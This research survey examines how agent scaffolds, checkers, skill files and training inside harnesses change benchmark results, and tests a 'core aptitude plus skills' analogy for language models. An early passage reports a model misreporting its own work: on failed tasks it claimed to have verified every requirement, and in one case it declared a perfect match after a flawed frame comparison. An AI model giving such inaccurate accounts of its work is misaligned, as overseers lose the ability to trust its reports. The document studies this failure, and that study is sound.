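The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct patch but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones, and that the software submits the first patch the checker accepts. If p is the chance that a patch is correct, the checker rejects a patch with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − f), and the chance of submitting a correct patch within k attempts is

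p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

If each attempt produces a correct patch with probability p = 0.3 and the checker accepts a wrong patch with probability f = 0.2, five attempts succeed 64% of the time. The system submits a wrong patch in about 30% of cases and accepts none in the remaining 6%. More attempts barely help, because the success rate cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)f), which is 68% here. After a few attempts, a better checker raises the success rate more than further retries do.

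Models often check their own work poorly. *Finding the Right Fit* examined the 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. The model wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified all the requirements. One task was to design a games console whose simulated picture had to match a reference exactly. The model compared frame 60 from its own simulation with frame 40 from its design, found no difference and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. Before a run ends, openJiuwen prompts the model to check every requirement again, and here the model spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison.

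Software that carries out the check itself can do better. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small open models that fit on an ordinary graphics card. When the model says a task is finished, the scaffold checks the files the model was supposed to produce and makes it continue if the checks fail. Turning off five of the six interventions at this stage lowered the average score on 18 new tasks by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instructions into the task's text did not make up for the loss in these small models.

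Larger models often run tests unprompted. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that models which ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving a task. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% success rate to 67%. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because a model close to a solution has something worth testing.

### Written skill files

A scaffold can also give a model a procedure to follow. A skill file is a written guide to one kind of task, such as how to set up and run a project's tests. It sits in a folder that may also contain scripts, templates and worked examples. The scaffold gives the model a list of available skills, and the model chooses which ones to open. The instructions then become part of the model's context, while its parameters stay the same.

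*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much these files help on 87 tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist over an hour. Each came with skill files that people had written for that type of work, and the files could not contain the answer. The study tested 18 pairings of a model and a scaffold on every task, with and without the files. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skill files (47.2%) beat the larger Claude Opus 4.7 without them (42.1%).

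The task selection probably inflates these gains, because reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference. The benchmark also supplies the right files, which a user may not have. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents under increasingly realistic conditions. Performance was best when the researchers told the agent to load all the right files. It fell when the agent had to decide whether to load them, and fell further when the researchers mixed in irrelevant files from a collection of 34,000.

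The benefit varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. *SkillsBench* attributes this to pretraining, which covers programming much better than, say, scientific signal processing. If that is right, many of the files supply procedures that the model doesn't know or can't recall.

When the team asked three models to write skill files for each task and then solve it using only those files, the results got worse.

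| Model and scaffold | Change with human-written files | Change with model-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Model-written skill files did not help, though they should have helped at least a little if skill files only remind a model of what it already knows. This suggests that human-written files add knowledge. But a review of the runs found three reasons for the poor results. The models never opened some of the files, writing them took effort away from the task, and some gave confident but wrong advice. Only the wrong advice was clearly due to a lack of knowledge.

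On an earlier version of the benchmark, model-written files lowered the pass rate by a smaller average of 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026). Human-written files also lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by up to 39.3 points. The largest drops came on tasks the model already did well, where the file gave conflicting advice. The difference between the two versions does not show that models have become worse at writing skill files, because the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists eight tasks in the current set that were not in an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have new instructions or files.

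### The same model in different scaffolds

Changing the whole scaffold can make as much difference as adding skill files. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in a standard scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues take these figures from a leaderboard kept by the software vendor Morph. The six leading models in SEAL scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a gap about half as large as the one between Opus 4.5's two scores. Removing software can also help. When the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

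Zhang and colleagues use evidence like this to argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly strong. They tested the claim with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had neither retries nor context compression. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

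| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The team made this result likely by picking models close together on a leaderboard and deliberately building very different scaffolds. The experiment shows that a scaffold can matter more than the choice of model, but not that it usually does.

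Dan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran three open-weight models on 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, using three scaffolds that people already use for real work. Scores varied between scaffolds by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded. The model accounted for 2.65%, about nine times the scaffold's 0.29%, and the particular pairing of model and scaffold accounted for 0.36%. The rest was variation between individual runs.

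Both results can be right, because the size of each effect depends on what the researchers compare. The scaffold will look more important relative to the model if the three models are similar, and less important if the three scaffolds are all well built. Any estimate of how much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold therefore applies only to the models, scaffolds and tasks tested.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can also differ in how many tokens they use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger difference, from tests of two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the range of chance, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per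 solved task as the Goose scaffold.

Much of that 40-fold gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. With one of the models, the Goose figures come to about 13,000 tokens per task over an average of 18 turns, or just over 700 tokens a turn. That seems too few if every turn sends the instructions and the earlier conversation to the model again. Vats and Golev accept that differences in counting may contribute, but they consider the ratio robust. In *Harness-Bench*, a larger comparison with other models and tasks, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose.

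Their finding about how runs fail is more convincing, because it held for both models. When Goose runs failed, the model had usually stopped without claiming a solution. Failed OpenHands runs more often ended with a wrong solution or reached the turn limit, while failed OpenCode runs more often timed out. Two scaffolds with the same pass rate can therefore need quite different supervision.

### When the ranking of models reverses

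The largest comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best scaffold than in the worst. The tenth, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

Qwen's collapse was partly due to a missing file-reading tool. In the runs the team inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, nearly all of them to read a file. Other models read files through the command line. Even when Qwen did the same, it sometimes kept deliberating without writing a plan or producing any files. It had the same knowledge in both scaffolds, but it was much worse at adapting to Goose.

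*Finding the Right Fit* found that no scaffold was best for all ten models it tested. On Terminal-Bench 4, the choice of scaffold determined which of two leading models scored higher.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% | +8 |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% | −13 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% | −17 |
| PI | 30% | 60% | −30 |

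Each pairing attempted each of the 63 tasks only once, so differences of several points could be luck, but the 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI is too large to be luck. In this table, which model is better at command-line work depends on the scaffold.

The evidence is mixed on whether models do best in their own maker's scaffold. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the study's three benchmarks, but on the third it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex. Scaffolds that cost more to run did not always produce higher scores. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

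### Separating the model from the scaffold

To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, researchers need to test each of at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from SkillsBench's) reports such a comparison on 67 workplace tasks involving documents in up to ten languages. A program grades each result from 0 to 1 by the requirements it meets.

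| | Codex | Claude Code | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.612 | 0.797 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.698 | 0.923 | 0.225 |
| **Gain from the model** | **0.086** | **0.126** | |

The average effect of each change is

model effect = (0.086 + 0.126) / 2 = 0.106

scaffold effect = (0.185 + 0.225) / 2 = 0.205

so switching from Codex to Claude Code helped about twice as much as switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The two effects do not simply add up, because the newer model gained more from the better scaffold. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

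interaction = 0.225 − 0.185 = 0.040

Because of the interaction, how much of the gain is attributed to each change depends on which is made first. Going from the worst cell of the table to the best adds 0.311. The new model accounts for 0.086 of that (28%) if it is introduced before the new scaffold, and 0.126 (41%) if it is introduced after. Neither order is more correct, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between the model and the scaffold.

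Whether the model and the scaffold interact at all depends partly on whether gains are measured as differences or as ratios. Claude Code multiplied the scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by nearly the same factor, about 1.30 and 1.32. The effects of the model and the scaffold may therefore multiply, as those of pretraining and post-training might.

The choice of scaffold could even hide the new model's improvement. When the team tested both models in two more scaffolds, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by 0.069 in OpenClaw but by only 0.005 in Hermes. A Hermes user could reasonably have concluded that the new version was no better at these tasks, even though the improvement in Claude Code was large.

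These scores are slightly high, because each is the average grade from the best of three runs. The benchmark also reports scores based on the best of three attempts at each task. By that measure, the gap between Codex and Claude Code shrinks from 0.225 to 0.141 for Opus 4.8 and from 0.185 to 0.062 for Opus 4.7. Much of Codex's disadvantage was therefore due to unreliability, since both models could often do the work in Codex but not on every attempt.

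### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

As models improve, they might take over tasks the scaffold now handles, such as setting time limits and running tests. More of the system's ability would then come from the model and less from the scaffold.

A scaffold can make a large difference to a very small model. Wang and Huang tested a version of Google's Gemma 4 from the two-billion-parameter class. It scored 0.821 in their scaffold, Mingbird, and 0.271 in the best of three others. In the other scaffolds the model mostly stopped early, and 53 of the 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the limit was at least ninety minutes. Wang and Huang also designed the comparison, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

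Yao and colleagues found that, among larger models, those with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that variation fell at every step up the ranking by score. Leaving out Qwen weakened it to −0.67. The pattern looks different for the rate of complete solutions, which varied by 9.1 points between scaffolds for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average score, and by 5.1 for Gemma-4-31B, one of the two weakest. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task once, so chance may account for a good part of both ranges.

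*PolyWorkBench* suggests the opposite, since in both model families compared here, the newer and higher-scoring model depended more on its scaffold. Across the benchmark's four scaffolds, Opus 4.8's score varied by 0.225 and the older Opus 4.7's by 0.188. Among models from the Chinese company Z.ai, the newer GLM-5.2's score varied by 0.064 and GLM-5.1's by only 0.009.

Floors and ceilings probably explain some of this disagreement. Suppose a better scaffold always triples the odds of success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would rise to about 3%, one at 50% to 75%, and one at 97% to 99%. Only the middle model gains many percentage points, even though the odds triple for all three. The extremes in the data fit this pattern. Scores barely depended on the scaffold when a model could do very little of the work, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4 (between 3% and 10% in every scaffold),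 or nearly all of it, as with GLM-5.3 on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (around 96% in every scaffold).

A narrow range of scores across scaffolds on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer needs its scaffold. The same model may depend heavily on the scaffold for harder tasks, as Claude Opus 5 did on Terminal-Bench 4, where its score ranged from 30% to 57% depending on the scaffold. Strong models seem to need less help with basic steps, such as calling tools correctly and not stopping too early, but users give them harder work, in which other parts of the scaffold matter. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, but did not remove them. They also cite an automated search for a better scaffold that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

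### Models trained inside scaffolds

All these comparisons treat the model and the scaffold as separate, freely swappable parts. But developers increasingly train models inside scaffolds, so a model's parameters may already be adapted to some scaffolds. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation. Scaffolds once handled most of the planning, tool use, checking and error recovery, but developers now also train models to do these things.

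During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worked on tasks in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode and PI, and in DeepSeek's own scaffold (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek also merged the parameters of models it had trained in different scaffolds. It warns that a model that overfits to one scaffold may do much worse in another.

DeepSeek then tested the finished model in eight configurations of six scaffolds, changing nothing else. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 8.7-point range on DeepSWE is about as large as the gap between SEAL and Claude Code for Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek describes the model as robust. Familiarity with the scaffolds doesn't explain the order of the scores. OpenCode, in which the model had trained, gave the lowest score on DeepSWE, while the highest came from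 mini-SWE, a very simple scaffold that the report does not list among those used for training.

*Finding the Right Fit* cites a result from other researchers that shows how much such training can change. The researchers used a system called Polar to run reinforcement learning on one model in several existing scaffolds. The model improved by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which the model's maker supplies, and by 22.6 points in Codex, most likely because it could already work well in Qwen Code but not in Codex. Before this training, someone comparing the two scaffolds could have blamed the software for the model's poor results in Codex. Yet training removed much of the problem by changing the model's parameters, with no change to the software.

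This also makes the table for the two Opus models harder to interpret. The gain of 0.225 from moving Opus 4.8 to Claude Code may come partly from better software and partly from training that suits that software. If Anthropic trained the model in Claude Code, the "scaffold effect" includes some post-training. Testing finished models cannot separate these two causes. To do that, a developer would have to train copies of one base model in different scaffolds and test every copy in every scaffold.

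## Does the analogy of skills on top of a core aptitude hold?

Many people picture a language model as having a general core aptitude that comes from pretraining and particular skills that later training and the scaffold add. This resembles an old theory of human intelligence, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have a core aptitude.

### General, fluid and crystallized intelligence

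In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures. The correlation between two tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman explained the pattern with a single underlying ability, general intelligence, or g.

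Psychologists estimate g with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce the correlations among many scores. With one factor, the formula is

score on a test = λ × g + everything specific to that test

Here the scores and g are in standard units, and the test's loading, λ, is how strongly the score depends on g. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for the first test and 36% for the second. In people, the average share across a set of tests is usually 40% to 50%.

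These figures show a pattern but not its cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern doesn't require such a capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Two tests will share about 250 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. That is close to the correlation psychologists find in people, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

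In 1963 Raymond Cattell distinguished between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as completing an abstract visual pattern. Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge and skill, such as a large vocabulary. On Cattell's account, people use fluid intelligence to acquire crystallized intelligence. In the analogy, the base model corresponds to fluid intelligence, and the skills it gains later correspond to crystallized intelligence.

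The analogy's two parts match the stages of training poorly. Pretraining supplies most of a model's facts, which Cattell would have counted as crystallized intelligence, while reinforcement learning trains long chains of reasoning, which look more fluid. It is fairer to the analogy to define "core" as whatever the base model has, including facts, and four predictions then follow.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
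|---|---|
| A better core improves every skill | A better base model that is no better at many tasks |
| Training can add a skill without changing the core | Practice on one task that changes results on unrelated tasks |
| Developers can take a skill out without harming the rest | A skill that survives the attempt, or damage to other skills |
| The core limits what training can add | Weak and strong base models that end up equally able after the same training |

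### Models that do well at one thing do well at others

If a better core improves every skill, models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on the rest, and they do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Those models are old now, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer data, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

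The subject of a benchmark has surprisingly little effect on how models rank. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between model rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories.

Test scores may correlate more strongly across models than across people partly because tests measure models more precisely. A model does not get tired, and it can answer thousands of questions. When two tests are equally reliable, the measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by their reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If the true correlation is 0.60, tests with a reliability of 0.80, about the level Ilić and Gignac expect for human tests in practice, will give a correlation of 0.48. Tests with a reliability of 0.97, which is typical of the benchmarks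 they used, will give 0.58. Precision therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The human categories did not carry over to language models. Ilić and Gignac had sorted their 12 tests into four kinds of ability that psychologists recognise in people, including fluid reasoning. A statistical model with those four factors beneath a general one gave impossible results, such as negative variances. They had counted both HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and a set of elementary mathematics problems as tests of fluid reasoning, but scores on the two correlated at only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had counted as a reading test.

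The structure that fit the data had a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading, but no separate fluid factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or just achievement, the accumulated result of training.

### Why scores can agree without a common cause

Newer models usually have more parameters, more training data and more post-training than older ones, so their scores in every subject would rise together even if each subject needed completely separate work. The invented scores below show how strong this effect can be.

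| Model and year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2023 | 30 | 42 |
| B, 2023 | 34 | 38 |
| C, 2024 | 50 | 62 |
| D, 2024 | 54 | 58 |
| E, 2025 | 70 | 82 |
| F, 2025 | 74 | 78 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. But across all six models, the two subjects correlate at 0.97, because scores in both rise every year. A factor analysis of these scores would find a very strong general factor.

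Krakauer checked how much of the pattern comes from when models were released. Across 19 models scored on five benchmarks of exam knowledge, mathematics, science and code, the largest dimension captured 90% of the variation. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After Krakauer removed that trend, the largest dimension still captured 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

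So for these models, time was not the whole explanation. But controlling for release date still leaves the effect of money. In any given month, the richest companies can afford larger models, better data and more practice in every subject, so their models should do better in all of them whether or not a common aptitude exists.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a large public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor seemed to be little more than a proxy for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. This model removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling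 laws.

That doesn't rule out a core, since larger models might do better at everything because they have a better one. But it does mean that the general factor on this leaderboard adds little to what one could learn by counting parameters. Size mattered less in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where it correlated with the general factor at 0.54. The square of that is 0.29, so about 70% of the variation in general scores had to come from something else, such as the quality of the training data.

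Benchmark scores can agree because the questions have a similar form. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 89 benchmarks in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*. The models' ranking on MMLU's history questions was closer to their ranking on its chemistry questions than to their ranking on another benchmark's history questions. Scores also agreed unusually well between benchmarks with the same format, such as true-or-false questions. Part of what looks like a general aptitude may therefore be skill at a particular kind of test, or the result of training on material that resembles it.

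### What remains beside the general dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis, looked for further dimensions in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The largest dimension captured about half of the variation. Models scored high on the second if they were good at working as agents, for instance at operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The second dimension was only borderline statistically significant.

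Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence for the contingent world.

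Krakauer also removed the general dimension and found that most pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The average is weak support for this, because the method nearly guarantees a value close to this. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general dimension, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −1/4, even if no ability comes at another's expense. He also found that competition mathematics stayed together with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming problems, which is more informative than the average.

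Wu, Bao and colleagues compared benchmarks in a way that depends less on the form of the questions. For each benchmark, they searched billions of tokens of ordinary web text for a small set of tokens, which they call the benchmark's signature, whose perplexity predicted how well the 32 models did on that benchmark. Two benchmarks overlap if the models that have relatively high perplexity on one signature also have relatively high perplexity on the other.

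By this measure, benchmarks that test the same function had an average overlap of 0.285, compared with 0.105 for those that test different functions. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, while coding overlapped least with the other functions. Knowledge benchmarks overlapped substantially with reasoning benchmarks, which makes it harder to justify treating knowledge and reasoning as separate layers.

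However, the low overlaps are poor evidence against a core. Before comparing signatures, Wu and colleagues rescaled each model's perplexities to remove differences in how well the models predict text in general, which are the differences a core aptitude would produce. With billions of tokens to choose from and only 32 models, some tokens must also have entered the signatures by chance, which would push the overlaps towards zero. But the team tested the method on models it had not used in the search and reports that it still worked.

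### A speed-up that missed one benchmark

A better way to look for a core is to find a period when general ability improved unusually fast and check whether every skill also improved faster. Progress on the ECI sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but progress on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, did not. Epoch AI also examined the length of tasks that agents can complete and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For each of the four measures, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the later ones.

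Two straight lines best described progress on the ECI, task length and mathematics, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the other. On WeirdML, a single line fitted best. Yet WeirdML's weight in Epoch AI's general dimension was 0.26, similar to that of most other benchmarks that contribute heavily to it. Models that are good at other things are also good at WeirdML, but whatever sped up their improvement elsewhere from 2024 did not do so on WeirdML.

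Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, as it should have if a better core had caused the acceleration. The more likely cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. This also fits the equal-loss comparisons, in which o3 far outscored GPT-4o without a better pretraining loss. This explanation is compatible with the analogy, since skills that developers add on top should help only with the tasks they suit. But it undermines treating the ECI as a measure of the core, because it implies that the ECI rose faster without the core improving any faster.

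The evidence from WeirdML is limited. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in pace. WeirdML also bars external tools, and Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who is not allowed to write. If that comparison is right, WeirdML scores might not reflect an improvement that users would notice.

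The analogy predicts that a better core improves every skill, which is plausible for pretraining but unproven. Larger and better-trained base models tend to be better at most things, but so much besides any core aptitude improves at the same time that we can't tell why from correlations between benchmarks.

### One number for ability

The ECI and similar indices assume a single scale. For its mathematics and WeirdML indices, Epoch AI used a standard formula from educational testing:

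chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. Researchers choose the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the results. The ECI applies much the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

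Each model gets only one θ, so a model that is excellent at operating a computer but poor at vision gets a score in between. The ECI is a useful summary of benchmark results, but the spacing of its scale depends on the assumed curve, so a twenty-point gap may not represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They see no principled way to list the huge number of possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count.

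Suppose model A scores 80 on mathematics and 60 on office tasks, while model B scores 65 and 75. With equal weights, both average 70. If mathematics counts for 60%, A leads 72 to 69, and if it counts for 40%, B leads 71 to 68. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that none of these weightings is the correct one.

They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond any human's with failures that few humans would have. They compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence. So one absurd mistake is weak evidence about a system's general ability. A high IQ score is weak evidence too, because any link between IQ tests and wider ability holds in humans, and we can't assume it also holds in machines.

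They say that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, but among language models the correlations are strong. In the example above, A and B swap ranks because they are close together. A model that scored 90 on both tasks would beat them under any weighting. A single index therefore loses fairly little when comparing language models that are years apart. It is much less reliable for comparing models of similar strength, such as the two leading models whose order on Terminal-Bench 4 depended on the scaffold, and worse still for comparing a model with a person.

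Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also makes the analogy harder to state. If intelligence is not a single quantity, "a better core" can only mean a base model that is better at most of the tasks someone has chosen to measure.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit one skill in a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to release the model's weights, which would let anyone run or modify it. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the release, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning environments to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while keeping its general programming ability.

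Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws. The version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, and the version with them scored 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The measures doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But its score was still 48 points higher than Kimi K3's, and would have been 57.5 points higher without them. About five sixths of the improvement in hacking therefore remained after the hacking material was removed.

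To exploit or repair a flaw in software, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it goes wrong, run a test and interpret the error. If a developer removes every example of an attack from the training data but keeps training the model to fix bugs, the model will still practise most of the abilities an attacker needs.

The model may also have kept some security knowledge from pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, keeping security material out of the later training would not have let Moonshot undo what the base model had already learned. Filtering such material out of the pretraining text might have lowered the score further.

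It is harder to judge whether the rest of the model escaped harm. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked above every other open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index, and even above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so any harm must have been modest. But the extra reinforcement learning would have raised the model's scores anyway and could have hidden a small loss. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro on ordinary programming tasks would settle the question.

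In this case, the prediction that developers can remove a skill without harming the rest fails mainly because so little of the skill was removed. Hacking was not separate from the model's programming ability. A skill that overlaps less with others, such as knowledge of one obscure field, might be easier to remove.

### Adding skills and reaching limits

Skill files perfectly fit the idea of adding a skill without changing the core, because they don't alter any of the model's parameters. Training fits it much less well, since practice at combining string functions made a model better at an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and reinforcement learning on one kind of problem sometimes made models worse at others.

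If "core" means the abilities that help with many different tasks, the analogy's prediction that later training leaves the core unchanged is false for at least some reinforcement learning. A defender of the analogy could say that combining steps is just another skill and that the core stayed the same. But that reply would work for any result, because it defines the core as whatever training has not changed yet.

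The evidence better supports the idea that the core limits what later training can add. In the experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning helped little when the base model was weak or lacked the component skills a task required. But these limits are practical ones that depend on the training method. A model that makes no progress from its own attempts may learn quickly from a stronger model's solutions.

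That does not refute the prediction, any more than a pupil who learns from a good teacher refutes the idea of aptitude. It does mean that researchers cannot infer the highest level a base model could reach from a failure of reinforcement learning. To find that level, they would have to give weak and strong base models the same training, with every method available, until neither improved further. If the weak ones always stopped at a lower level, the core would be a real limit. The experiments in earlier sections were much less exhaustive, so they support the claim that particular kinds of training have limits, but not that base models have a fixed ceiling.

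### Knowledge and aptitude in the same weights

The analogy fails most clearly when it assumes that aptitude exists separately from what the model has learned. In Cattell's theory, people use fluid intelligence to learn. A language model starts pretraining with random parameters and no ability to reason. It learns both facts and reasoning from the same text, through adjustments to the same parameters. When it trains on a discussion of a software bug, one adjustment can make it better at both recalling a function's name and tracing an error to its source.

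In the experiment with invented biographies, a model's ability to use a fact depended on how it had learned that fact, not on a separate aptitude for using any stored fact.

Later training also changes knowledge and reasoning, and developers now mix some of the data used in it into the end of pretraining. So there is no stage at which the core aptitude is complete and only skills remain to be added.

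Psychologists try to separate fluid from crystallized intelligence by giving people problems unlike anything they have studied. This is difficult with language models, because Epoch AI and other outside researchers don't know what the training data contains and so can't tell which problems are unlike it. A puzzle that looks new to a person may closely resemble thousands of training examples, so a high score could come from knowledge, reasoning or both.
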